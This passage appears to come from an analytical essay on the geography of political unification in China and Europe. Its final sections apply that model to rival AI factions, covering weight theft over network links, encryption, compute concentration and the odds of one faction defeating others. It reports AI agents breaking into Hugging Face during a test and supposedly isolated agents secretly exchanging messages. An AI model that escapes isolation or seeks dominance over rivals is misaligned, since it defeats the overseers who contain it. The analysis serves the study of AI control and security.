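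The Mongols completed their conquest in 1279. Hoffman suggests that China might have stayed divided if they had never come, and the long stalemate before their arrival makes that plausible. Defenders of the steppe explanation would answer that China was regularly invaded from the north and that another conqueror would probably have appeared. The enriched version of the simulation, which includes the steppe and the fertile loess soils, offers them some support, because some of its Chinese empires begin in eastern Mongolia and Manchuria, the region that produced the Liao and the Jin.

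The case leaves the theory of path dependence with a smaller role, because the legacy of earlier unity helped more in keeping an empire together than in creating one. A shared script and a trained bureaucracy did not make the states of 1200 merge, but they helped the Mongols govern the south as part of one empire after conquering it.

### Running history again

Historians cannot rerun the Song period without the Mongols, but researchers can restart a simulation from any map. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues did this to test whether early events lock a region into one outcome. They conclude that the rise of a dominant state is "neither fluke nor destiny".

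China became more unified than Europe whether the simulations began with Rome dominant or with a state the size of Charlemagne's, and it still did when they included random crises.

These runs show that the model has very little path dependence. The starting map matters for a while, but then the land and the rules of war pull each region back towards its usual pattern. The runs also show that China could reunite without an inherited script, tax system or ideal of unity, because a fallen dynasty in the model leaves its successor only territory. This suggests that the inheritance was unnecessary, but the experiment cannot measure how much it helped in reality.

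The runs also don't rule out rare outcomes. The baseline results rest on 30 simulations. If an outcome never appears in 30 independent runs, its true probability could still be as high as 9.5 percent by the usual 95 percent standard, because an event with that probability would be missing from all 30 about one time in twenty. The narrow bands around the results show uncertainty about the average across runs. Individual runs vary more than that, and the one history that actually happened may not have been close to the average.

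The model also divides luck among many small events. Europe has 1,285 cells, and if a typical one had a conflict in one period out of five, the region would see about 128,000 conflicts over the 500 periods. Each could transfer at most one cell, so good and bad luck would largely cancel out. In Hui's account, luck is concentrated in a few decisions, such as a king dismissing his best general because of a rumour. The version of the model with random crises is closer to this, because a single bad draw can break up an empire, although no single draw can create one.

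## Tests that separate geography from institutions and chance

Most explanations of the contrast between China and Europe are compatible, and scholars who seem to disagree often just emphasise different causes. But the explanations contradict each other on three questions.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think geography alone was enough to produce the difference. Their simulated states have no churches, tax offices or examinations, yet China still unifies and Europe does not. Scheidel thinks the environment only tilted the odds, and he attributes much of the outcome to the decay of taxation. Turchin also starts from geography, but he focuses on the steppe rather than the terrain.

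Grzymala-Busse's study of papal conflict suggests that institutions explain something geography does not, since borders multiplied on land that had not changed. The simulation suggests only that the contrast between Europe and China could have arisen without institutional causes. Both findings can be right, because a cause can contribute to an outcome that would have happened anyway.

Hui and Hoffman think the outcome could easily have been different, while Scheidel thinks it could not, at least in Europe after Rome. Showing that geography mattered a great deal would not settle this disagreement. If the land gave Europe a 70 percent chance of staying divided and China a 30 percent chance, geography would explain most of the contrast, but Europe would still have united in three histories out of ten.

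### What two cases cannot show

China and Europe differ in their coastlines, mountains, farmland, distance from the steppe, scripts, religions, taxes, marriage customs and ways of recruiting officials. With only two cases, each difference matches the outcome perfectly. Estimating nine separate effects would require at least ten regions, and many more for a reliable answer. Adding centuries helps less than it seems to, because each dynasty inherited land and institutions from the one before.

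Controlling for institutions by comparing only places with similar ones, as researchers often do, misleads if geography shaped those institutions. Suppose a compact plain raises a region's unification index by 0.2 because armies cross it easily, and by another 0.4 because it makes a central bureaucracy affordable, for a full effect of 0.6. A researcher who compares only regions with bureaucracies will find an effect of 0.2 and credit the other 0.4 to institutions.

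The comparison can even reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose a region develops a bureaucracy if it has either a compact plain or an exceptional founder, and only the founder promotes unity. Suppose also that half of all regions have such a founder, whether or not they have a plain. Among regions with bureaucracies, all those without a plain had an exceptional founder, but only half of those with a plain did. The regions without plains will therefore be more unified, and the plain will appear to reduce unity although it has no effect.

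Ignoring institutions creates the opposite problem, because we then attribute to geography anything that happened to coincide with it. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues avoid both errors by building a model world that contains only geography. They acknowledge that geography can work through institutions, social norms and ethnic divisions. But their method cannot measure how much institutions contributed in the real world, which they leave to future work.

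### Forecasts for other regions

The simulation also covers other parts of the world and was not tuned to any region's borders, so its results there are a further test.

In the simulations, a large state regularly emerges in northern India but does not always conquer the whole subcontinent. In the run shown, it covers about as much land as the Delhi sultanate did at its peak. The rugged Deccan plateau and the tropical heat slow its expansion southward, while the Himalayas, the Thar Desert and thick jungles limit it elsewhere. Historically, Mughal armies did march into Kashmir, Ladakh and Tibet, but they lacked the food and forage to establish permanent rule north of India. This fits a model in which poor land attracts few conflicts.

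Large states also form in the Middle East, but deserts and rough terrain usually keep them from taking the whole region. In Southeast Asia, heat and rugged land keep states small, and the region ends up more divided than Europe. Historically, the Khmer, Taungoo and Siamese kingdoms did grow large, but according to the paper, each dominated only part of the region, and only briefly.

Turchin and Scheidel disagree about whether large states kept re-forming in Southeast Asia, so whether the last forecast succeeded depends on whose account we accept. Five regions can be ranked from most to least unified in 120 ways, so a model would be unlikely to get the whole order right by chance. But without an agreed historical ranking, whether the model's order is right remains a matter of judgement.

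The model does much worse outside Eurasia. The baseline simulation produces several large agrarian states in sub-Saharan Africa, but before 1500 such states lasted only in Ethiopia. In the Americas it puts empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, although states had developed furthest in Mesoamerica and the Andes.

| Region | Forecast | History before 1500 | Change made for the region |
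|---|---|---|---|
| India | A large northern state, rarely the whole subcontinent | Large northern states, such as the Delhi sultanate | None |
| Middle East | Large states, incomplete unification | Several large empires | None |
| Southeast Asia | Small states | Mostly small states, some larger ones for short periods | None |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Several large states | Many small states | Conquest starts later, and hot land yields less |
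| Americas | Empires in Argentina and the eastern United States | Large states in Mesoamerica and the Andes | Maize spreads slowly, and guano enriches the Cusco area |

The paper traces both failures mainly to its crop data. The data overestimate yields in hot regions, and all 50 of the most productive cells in the data lie in Argentina or the United States. Those yields assume that people across the Americas could grow maize from 1000 BCE. Farmers in Mexico domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago, but it spread slowly across different climates. The earliest evidence that people ate it in the middle Ohio Valley dates from around 900 CE. Without iron tools, farmers may also have struggled to break the tough prairie sod.

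For Africa, the authors delayed the start of conquest by 150 periods, or 750 years, to represent the region's isolation from Eurasia. They also lowered yields in hot places, where disease harmed people and farm animals. For the Americas, they introduced maize gradually and added the effect of guano, seabird and bat droppings that Andean farmers used as fertiliser. After these changes, the simulated Africa looks much more like the historical map, and the largest American states appear in Mesoamerica and the Andes.

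### Explanation or fitting?

A correction explains a failure if independent evidence supports it and it makes predictions about other cases that could prove wrong. It merely fits the data if its main justification is that it produces the right map.

The slow spread of maize is the best of the four corrections, because archaeologists can date the crop's arrival independently of the simulation. The lower yields in hot places also have some support, since the authors apply the same rule in Eurasia, cutting yields by 80 percent where average maximum temperatures reach 29.5°C. That could easily have eliminated the large Indian state, but the displayed run still produces one with the rule in place.

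The African delay is weaker, because isolation is a plausible reason for states to form later but does not imply a delay of 750 years in particular. The guano correction is the most doubtful. People did use guano, but the correction was applied around Cusco, the home of the Inca Empire, which is one of the states the model was meant to produce.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues report that their changes for Africa and the Americas leave Eurasia's results intact because of the distance. This helps their main finding, but it means the success in Eurasia is no evidence for changes made only in Africa or the Americas. They say the simplest version of their hypothesis falls short on both continents, and they fairly describe the model as a way to identify what is missing. The four changes that repair these two failures show what might have held states back, and the next step would be to test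 them on maps that were not used to choose them.

The corrected model makes one forecast of this kind. It produces a wide variety of states in the Americas, which the authors take as a hint that archaeologists have yet to find some complex societies there, similar to the one they uncovered in the Llanos de Moxos of northern Bolivia.

### How the main claim changed

The interpretation of the simulation has changed since the project began. *Fractured-Land and the Puzzle of Political Unification and Fragmentation*, an abstract for a seminar in Toulouse (Koyama 2019), describes topography as "necessary but not sufficient" for the contrast between Europe and China. On this view, the contrast disappears without mountains and seas, but they cannot produce it alone.

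By the following year the claim had reversed on both counts. The July 2020 draft by Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, *Fractured-Land and Political Fragmentation*, calls topography alone sufficient but not necessary. Its abstract calls fractured land "necessary and sufficient, within our model", but there the term covers both topography and the location of good farmland. In the abstract of their August version, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues wrote that either topography or productive land alone was sufficient. The 2022 revision and the 2023 article returned to "sufficient but not necessary". The reversal therefore came between March 2019 and July 2020, and the later changes are mostly changes of wording.

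The reversal may partly reflect which outcome is being explained. In the 2023 version without barriers, Europe also unified, but later than China. Barriers are therefore not needed to explain why China unified faster, but they seem necessary to explain why Europe stayed divided, as Koyama's abstract stated.

In the 2023 article, barriers alone reproduce nearly the whole contrast between Europe and China, even when all land is equally fertile. This contradicts the earlier claim that barriers were "not sufficient", and a change of definition cannot explain the contradiction. The model or its data must have changed in between, but the article's main text does not discuss the earlier claim.

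The reversal suggests that the simulation's split of credit between mountains and farmland is less stable than its finding that China unifies faster, which is mostly what the robustness checks test. It doesn't show that the published result is wrong, since researchers revise models and the 2023 version passed many more checks than a seminar abstract could report.

### Where borders fall

Studies of real borders do not rely on the simulation's assumptions about war. *Geography and State Fragmentation* (Kitamura and Lagerlöf, 2020) divides Europe and its surroundings into small cells and records the borders between sovereign states from 1500 until today. Borders tended to lie in rugged and mountainous terrain, along rivers and in rainy areas.

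The same study found that cells with more borders, especially stable ones, had denser populations and brighter lights at night, but were less developed than neighbouring cells with fewer borders. Kitamura and Lagerlöf think competition between states helped the centres of states more than their edges.

This supports the idea that terrain stops states from expanding, but it is stronger evidence about where borders lie than about how many borders there are. Even if France and Spain had formed for reasons unrelated to terrain, their armies might still have stopped at the Pyrenees.

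A later working paper, Kitamura and Lagerlöf's *Cities, Conflict, and Corridors* (2021), bears more directly on the number of states. It studies 685 battles between European great powers from 1525 to 1913. For each pair of capitals, it defines a corridor as the land within 50 kilometres of the shortest line between them. Battles clustered near these corridors except where seas, mountains or marshes interrupted them. France and Russia fought close to the direct route, while France and Britain often fought in places such as Ireland and Spain.

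They explain this with a model of two states on a line of length 1, which they divide halfway between their capitals. Each ruler wants more land but also wants his capital far from the enemy's. Rough terrain, g, makes a given distance safer. Each ruler's payoff is his land multiplied by

(distance between capitals)^(β(1 − g))

where β measures how much he cares about safety. In equilibrium the capitals end up β(1 − g) apart, so rougher terrain lets them sit closer together.

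The rulers can also unite and share the land, which gives each of them 1/2 minus S, the value he places on having his own state. With β = 1 and S = 0.12, uniting is worth 0.38 to each ruler. If g is 0.7, the capitals are 0.3 apart and staying separate is worth about 0.35, so the rulers unite. If g is 0.9, the capitals are 0.1 apart and staying separate is worth about 0.40, so the rulers keep their own states.

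The data broadly fit the geographic explanation. In 1800, capitals were closer together when seas or marshes lay between them, though the result for mountains came with caveats. Among all pairs of cities, those with more separating terrain between them were less likely to belong to the same state in 1900, even after accounting for distance. The pattern was similar in a smaller sample of cities that already existed in 800, so modern states probably did not create it by choosing where to build cities.

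This is the most direct evidence that barriers kept European places under different rulers. But it covers only Europe, so it cannot show that the same effects would have left China united. The weaker result for mountains also fits poorly with Diamond's argument, in which mountain barriers matter most.

Both terrain and earlier states help predict borders, even those drawn by colonial powers. European powers drew most of Africa's present borders, but *Endogenous Colonial Borders* finds that earlier political frontiers directly affected 62 percent of the borders between pairs of countries. Lakes, rivers and other water were the main border feature much more often than straight lines were.

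Tamkin, in *Deep Dive*, reports on research by Carl Müller-Crepon, Guy Schvitz and Lars-Erik Cederman, who argue that nationalism since the nineteenth century has redrawn borders to match ethnic groups more closely. Mountains may have helped keep those groups distinct in the first place, so this research does not cleanly separate the effect of ethnicity on borders from the effect of terrain.

Recent research also covers institutions that the simulation leaves out. Koyama and Desiree Desierto, for example, published an article on feudal political economy in 2025. A model that included both nobles and mountains could show whether each strengthened the other's effect. Other researchers can build on the 2023 simulation because its data are in a public archive.

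### Studies that could settle the questions

To test whether geography alone can explain China's unity, researchers could apply Kitamura and Lagerlöf's method to China. They would estimate from European cities how much seas, marshes, mountains and distance reduce the chance that two cities share a state, then use those estimates to predict which Chinese cities would have shared one. If the estimates predicted one large Chinese state, geography could explain China's unity with little role for institutions. If they predicted several states, something else must have joined them. The borders from periods when China was divided would provide a second check, because they should follow the predicted lines if geography shaped them.

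The simulation needs a similar test. Researchers would fix every value, including the corrections for heat, maize and isolation, before looking at a new set of regions and dates. Independent historians would then score the forecasts against a historical atlas. They should also score forecasts for the same places from a simple rule, such as "states are larger near the steppe", because the simulation explains little if it forecasts no better than the rule. Removing barriers while keeping secession would also help, since the existing test removes both.

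Testing whether institutions mattered requires institutional changes that geography did not cause. The deaths of rulers are promising because their timing is often accidental. Emperor Henry III's death, for example, weakened his dynasty's hold on the papacy and had nothing to do with Germany's terrain. Researchers could collect many such deaths, use the simulation to match places whose land gave them similar odds of unification, and compare places where a death changed who controlled the Church, the army or the taxes with places where it did not. If the borders still differed a century later, institutions had an effect that geography cannot explain. If the differences faded, geography probably reversed the effects of the change.

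The easiest way to test the role of chance is to run the simulation more often and report every run separately. Thirty runs without a united Europe are consistent with a probability of unification of up to 9.5 percent, and 300 such runs would lower that limit to about 1 percent. More runs would still test only the kind of chance included in the model, but Hui's argument depends on decisions by particular rulers.

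A smaller model could include those decisions. Simulating alliances across the whole world would be too slow, but simulating them among the seven Chinese states would be far easier. Each state could attack, join an alliance, bribe a rival's officials or stay neutral, and researchers could run the contest thousands of times from the map of 356 BCE, when Qin began its reforms. If Qin won only occasionally but some state nearly always united the country, Qin's victory was luck and geography made an empire likely. If several states often survived for centuries, Hui would be right that China could have stayed divided.

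## What could separate rival AI systems as mountains and seas separated states

Mountains and seas kept states apart in several ways. In the fractured-land simulation, straits make wars rarer and weaken overseas reinforcement, while rugged land makes more wars end without a winner and border cells more likely to secede. Scattered farmland gives several states a base, and in Hoffman's tournament model distance raises the fixed cost of fighting. Computer networks have no mountains or seas, but other things could have similar effects on AI factions.

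Matching those effects with parts of the AI industry is mostly inference. The available figures on chips, data centres and models were collected for other purposes. Today's AI systems also mostly serve the companies that built them, so measurements of companies and countries have to stand in for measurements of factions.

### Networks kept apart

Keeping computers offline is the nearest equivalent to a sea between rival AI systems. A rival cannot attack an offline computer over the internet, so it has to get a person or a device into the building. This makes attacks rarer but still possible. Iran kept the control computers at its Natanz uranium plant offline, but the Stuxnet worm reached them, probably on USB drives, and damaged centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010.

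The English Channel made invasion hard but let merchants through, whereas fully isolating a network blocks both attacks and trade. A faction that sells services or rents outside machines would lose most of its income by going offline, so commercial AI runs on connected computers.

Operators can also restrict a connection without cutting it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, or one terabyte in all. A thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit link in about 13 minutes. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, the theft takes more than 11 days, which gives the owner time to notice.

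Software can keep AI systems apart only if it is configured correctly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

Distance hardly weakens reinforcement between connected sites. A message crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second, so a faction that runs many copies of a model can use remote chips almost as well as nearby ones. Training one large model across distant sites is harder because the chips must constantly exchange a lot of data.

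A rival could restore some of the old effect of distance by cutting the links between an opponent's sites. If a faction has one unit of compute at each of four sites, its rival has one unit in total, and neither side has a defensive advantage, the faction wins 80 percent of contests while its sites are connected. With the links cut, each site fights alone and wins half of its contests.

### Keys and incompatible machines

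Encryption is the closest counterpart to terrain that makes conquest fail. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a rival with four times the compute could try them four times as fast and still have almost no chance of finding the right one. Mountains don't give this kind of protection, because in the contest function more resources always help.

Encryption protects a model less while it is in use, because ordinary machines have to decrypt the weights to run it. An attacker would therefore target the running machine, the staff or the place where the owner stores the decryption keys. Access keys, which let a user log in to rented computers, are an even weaker defence against the cloud company that rents them out, because it can usually cancel the keys.

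Stealing a model's weights also differs from taking land, because the owner keeps the original. The theft strengthens the thief and adds another holder of the same model. Only the computers that run it can be taken from their owner as a province can.

Differences in chips and software are a weaker barrier. Most developers write for CUDA, the software that runs on Nvidia's chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years, though they could train on Chinese ones at extra cost.

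Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* looked for signs of the hardware that AI developers had used. Of the 3,876 signs it found, 1,581 were of Nvidia hardware, and at least 40 percent of top models had no disclosure that the analysts could find. Signs of Google's own chips, called TPUs, came mostly from Google's models. Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, was the only notable developer whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. It also makes GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open models, so working with different hardware has not left it far behind.

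Different software might also protect a faction, because an attack written for one system often fails on another. But adapting an attack seems to be getting cheaper. In October 2026 Aiden Ament and colleagues, in a study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, had GLM-5.3 turn published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 per release. If adapting an attack to a new target costs another $1,000, different software would offer little protection.

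### Where the compute is

The simulation gives each region a fixed amount of farmland. The counterpart for AI is compute, and the largest concentrations are in the United States. In the November 2026 estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest site is the one Amazon and Anthropic share in New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene has about 824, slightly more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average.

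Epoch expects each of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so nobody can be sure that New Carlisle is bigger than Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covers 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI compute, and its maintainers focus on large, recent sites.

No site keeps the lead in computing capacity for long. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI lists New Carlisle, Microsoft's site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus among the record holders. Microsoft plans to have 2,263 megawatts in Wisconsin by 2028, more than twice the power of today's leader. North China's farmland gave the same area an advantage for well over a thousand years, but the leading computing site can change within a year.

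Outside the United States, compute is more widely spread than one would expect from the largest sites. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) studied nine cloud companies with about 70 percent of the world market. They counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large connected data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these regions, 132 had AI chips. They were in 33 countries, 24 of which had machines suitable for training models.

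Hawkins and her co-authors ask which country each data centre is in, where its owner comes from, and where the maker of its chips comes from. These can be three different countries. A field in medieval Burgundy could also have a distant overlord, but its soil did not depend on a foreign supplier. American and Chinese laws can require each country's companies to hand over data they store abroad, so a data centre's location doesn't settle who controls what happens inside it.

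Control of the wider supply chain is divided too. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with the "G7+", the group of rich democracies around the G7. China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. The G7+ dominates semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and has a slight edge in network equipment. The two are level in AI models.

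Rival AI factions that control different layers, such as chips and electricity, depend on each other, because a faction with only one of them can't run its systems. In Europe's scattered cores, by contrast, France and England could each feed an army from their own land. Mutual dependence may discourage open conflict for as long as it lasts, but it also gives each side a reason to seize the layers it lacks or learn to produce them.

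Some AI developers use data centres owned by their rivals. Epoch lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user, although the two companies compete. Some leading developers run mainly on compute rented from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). This could be where the analogy between AI factions and states is weakest, because a state rarely had to rent its core territory from an enemy who could evict it.

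### Borders and export controls

National borders still protect data centres. A faction that wanted to seize one abroad would need people there, and the local police and army could stop them. Borders don't block attacks over a network, so they separate factions only in contests for physical control of the machines.

US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China weaken one side without putting a barrier between the two. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. It has about 18 percent of Colossus 2's electrical power, so Colossus 2 gets roughly two and a half times as much computing out of each megawatt. This suggests that Huawei's main problem at Horinger is the quality of its chips.

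The national gap is wider. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these give Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its own 2028 memory supply, it would produce about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

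These ratios compare two chipmakers, and Chinese companies also own or rent Nvidia chips, so the gap between the countries is smaller. Controls that widen a gap still push towards hegemony, unless they hold back whichever side would otherwise dominate. On flat land, a side with 100 times the resources wins 99 percent of contests, and in Hoffman's model, a rival at such a disadvantage would not compete at all.

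Export controls on chips are also easy to remove, unlike a mountain range such as the Pyrenees. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. One decision in Washington could thus make up for two or three years of Chinese production.

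High fixed costs have a similar effect. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, which few organisations can spend. This keeps newcomers out but does little to protect small factions from a large one that has already paid.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Copying kept the rulers in Hoffman's account level with each other. Among AI developers, the best available measure of copying is how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed models. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate that this delay has averaged four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of model capabilities, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

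Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 within days of Kimi's release. The uncertainty ranges for Kimi and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, so the average delay is more reliable than the gap between any two models.

Tests of particular skills give delays of four to seven months, compared with three or four on the general index:

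| Measurement | Date | Delay of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch's general index | May 2026 | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch, hacking tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The rising numbers come from tests of different skills, so they aren't evidence that open models are falling behind. In hacking, the UK's AISI found that the gap has been narrowing, from an earlier measurement of 6 to 10 months. But its American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model at hacking when it came out in June, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

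Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the real gap is almost twice as large, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The post warns that its data are imperfect and that some hosting companies run open models badly, which could exaggerate the difference.

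Copying preserves division only when it is quick, because a long delay helps the leader. Publishing weights also creates new rivals, much as secession does in the fractured-land simulation. Anyone with enough computers can start an independent system from published weights, and Epoch estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI from a year or less earlier.

Weaker parties already use open-weight models to defend themselves. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for help during the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But the supply depends on a few companies. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek released most of the strongest open models in Epoch's May comparison, and they could stop publishing at any time. The weights already released would remain in circulation, but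 they would be far behind newer models within a year or two.

### Conquest without a map

In models that replace the map with a network, a missing connection can stop a conqueror, not just slow him down. *The strategy of conquest* (2021), by the economists Marcin Dziubiński, Sanjeev Goyal and David Minarsch, models rulers who can fight only the neighbours they are linked to. The winner of a fight takes the loser's resources and gains access to the loser's neighbours. The approach suits AI factions because two of them can be neighbours even on opposite sides of the world.

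The contest function needs one more term for this. If two sides have resources x and y, the first wins with probability

x^γ / (x^γ + y^γ)

where γ measures how strongly war rewards size. With γ = 1, this is the same formula that the fractured-land simulation uses on flat land. Multiplying both sides' resources by the same number changes nothing, as *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) points out for contests of this kind. The rapid growth of compute therefore doesn't alter anyone's odds unless some factions grow faster than others.

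Suppose a faction with 1 unit of resources wants to defeat two rivals, a weak one with 1 unit and a strong one with 2, and adds each loser's resources to its own. If γ is 1, its chance of beating both is 25 percent in either order. If γ is 2, the chance is still 25 percent if it attacks the weak rival first, but only 18 percent if it attacks the strong one first. A network can force the faction into the worse order if the strong rival is its only neighbour, because it must then defeat that rival to reach the weak one.

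When γ is 1, a faction with x units that fights a rival with y units takes all x + y with probability x/(x + y), so its expected resources stay at x. If all the factions stay linked and keep fighting, each one's chance of eventually holding everything therefore equals its starting share, whatever the order of the wars. A faction with 80 percent of all compute would end up alone in 80 percent of cases. Barriers that cause draws would delay this without changing the odds.

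If the network is cut into three groups of factions with no links between the groups, at least three factions survive. Lasting division therefore needs either complete gaps like these or a supply of new rivals, as in the fractured-land simulation.

Links can also restrain a strong faction by exposing it to more enemies. In Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' fractured-land simulation, a polity fighting several wars at once splits its resources among them in proportion to its enemies' strength. A faction with 4 units facing four enemies of 1 unit each would fight every war on equal terms. Software weakens this restraint, because a faction that has found a way into one kind of system can use the same method against many targets without dividing its resources.

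AI factions might also choose their targets more carefully than the simulated states do. *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019) tested a "greedy" rule, under which polities prefer to attack weak neighbours. Large polities quickly spread over all the available land, including places that had few large states in reality, and military technology made less difference. The rule was too aggressive to reproduce ancient history, but it could better describe a faction that scans every rival's defences before acting.

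Alliances add a second kind of link. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) calls a network of alliances "war-stable" if no two countries can add an alliance that leaves a third open to attack, and if no existing alliance is unnecessary. By this standard, a faction's safety depends on who could join forces against it as well as who can reach it.

### Switzerland and Zomia

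Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known comparison between terrain and technology in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* and returned to it in *d/acc* (2025). He believes that places that are easy to defend tend to develop freer forms of government. His examples are Switzerland and Zomia, the uplands of Southeast Asia, whose peoples long lived outside the control of the lowland states. He wants developers to prioritise technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power.

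Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues give two examples from the world wars as evidence that rough ground is hard to take, even for a modern army. Switzerland planned to withdraw into its central mountains if Germany invaded during the Second World War, and Italy and Austria-Hungary fought twelve battles along the Isonzo river in the First World War.

It is less certain that easy defence would lead to lasting independence. Small European states such as Switzerland also survived because their large neighbours kept each other in check. Zomia's people escaped the lowland states but could not restrain them. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues contrast Europe's medium-sized states with the tiny, fragile ones of Southeast Asia, and AI factions that could hide but not resist would resemble the Southeast Asian states.

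Buterin adds that he does not want defence "like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A castle protected its lord from his own peasants as well as from his enemies. An AI faction that nobody could attack would likewise be protected from the people who depended on it, which might harm them.

In a later essay, *Balance of power*, which ChainCatcher published in translation, Buterin argues that two natural limits once kept power from concentrating: distance, and the inefficiency of large organisations as they grew. He thinks these limits no longer hold in this century. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports his response, which is to connect new products to a dominant company's system without its permission, so that users can leave.

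His point about distance fits the history of the sea. Until the early fifteenth century, ships were too weak to carry an army across rough oceans, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues know of no major naval battle in the Atlantic, Pacific or Indian Ocean before 1500. Better ships and guns then turned the oceans into routes for conquest. Barriers between AI factions would be products of technology from the start, so they could disappear much faster.

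### The counterparts side by side

The ratings of strength here are judgements, since nobody measures these barriers on a common scale.

| Effect in the historical models | Nearest AI counterpart | Strength in late 2026 | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer meetings | Offline machines and networks | Strong if complete, but rare in commercial AI | Whoever runs the machines |
| More failed conquests | Encryption and access keys | Very strong for stored files, weaker for running models | Owners and cloud companies |
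| More failed conquests | Different chips and software | Weak | Chipmakers and developers |
| More failed conquests | National borders | Strong for buildings, weak for networks | Governments |
| Weaker reinforcement | Cut or restricted links between sites | Weak while networks function | Network operators and governments |
| Easier secession | Published weights | Strong while releases continue | A few developers, mostly Chinese |
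| Scattered resources | Chips, power and data centres in different hands | Mixed, because rivals depend on each other | Chipmakers, cloud companies and governments |
| Higher fixed costs | Price of data centres, export controls | High, but they favour the leader | Investors and the US government |
| Copying between rivals | Delay before open models catch up | Four to eight months | Developers |

Nearly every entry in the last column is a person, company or government that could deliberately change the barrier. Rulers could dig canals and build walls, but they could not move the Alps, so the strength of Europe's barriers did not depend on who was winning. A faction that took over a cloud company or a network operator would control some of the barriers meant to hold it back.

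### A faction with four times the compute

To illustrate how much each kind of barrier might contribute, suppose an advance gives one faction four times the effective compute of its rival, which copies the advance after four months. Suppose also that they have one contest a month, with odds given by the contest function from the fractured-land simulation. With a barrier of 2, the value for very rugged land, the stronger faction wins 0.8/3, or 27 percent, of contests and waits an average of 3.75 contests for a success. With a barrier of 0.2, it wins 0.8/1.2, or 67 percent, and waits an average of 1.5.

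| Situation | Success per contest | Average wait | Chance of a success within four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier of 0.2, monthly contests | 67% | 1.5 months | 99% |
| Barrier of 2, monthly contests | 27% | 3.75 months | 71% |
| Barrier of 2, and only a third of the compute at three of four sites counts | 22% | 4.5 months | 63% |
| Barrier of 0.2, contests a tenth as often | 67% | 15 months | 24% |
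| Barrier of 2, contests a tenth as often | 27% | 37.5 months | 10% |

With these numbers, making contests rarer protects the weaker faction more than making each one harder. Even a low barrier with rare contests is safer than a high barrier with monthly ones. Quick copying also protects the weaker faction. In the second row, the leader's chance of a success would rise from 71 to 92 percent if the rival needed eight months to catch up instead of four.

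The values of 2 and a tenth describe ancient battlefields and seas, and nobody has estimated them for attacks on computers. The biggest difference is probably how often contests happen. In the simulation, a cell has at most one border conflict of its own every five years, so 3.75 contests take almost 19 years. An automated attacker might try a hundred times a month, and at that rate it would succeed after about a day.

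To make that attacker wait 19 years, the barrier would have to be about 18,000 instead of 2. This assumes each attempt is independent, which is too pessimistic, because a defender who repairs a weakness also blocks later attempts that rely on it. Strong encryption easily exceeds 18,000, but an ordinary login page or an employee with a password probably does not.

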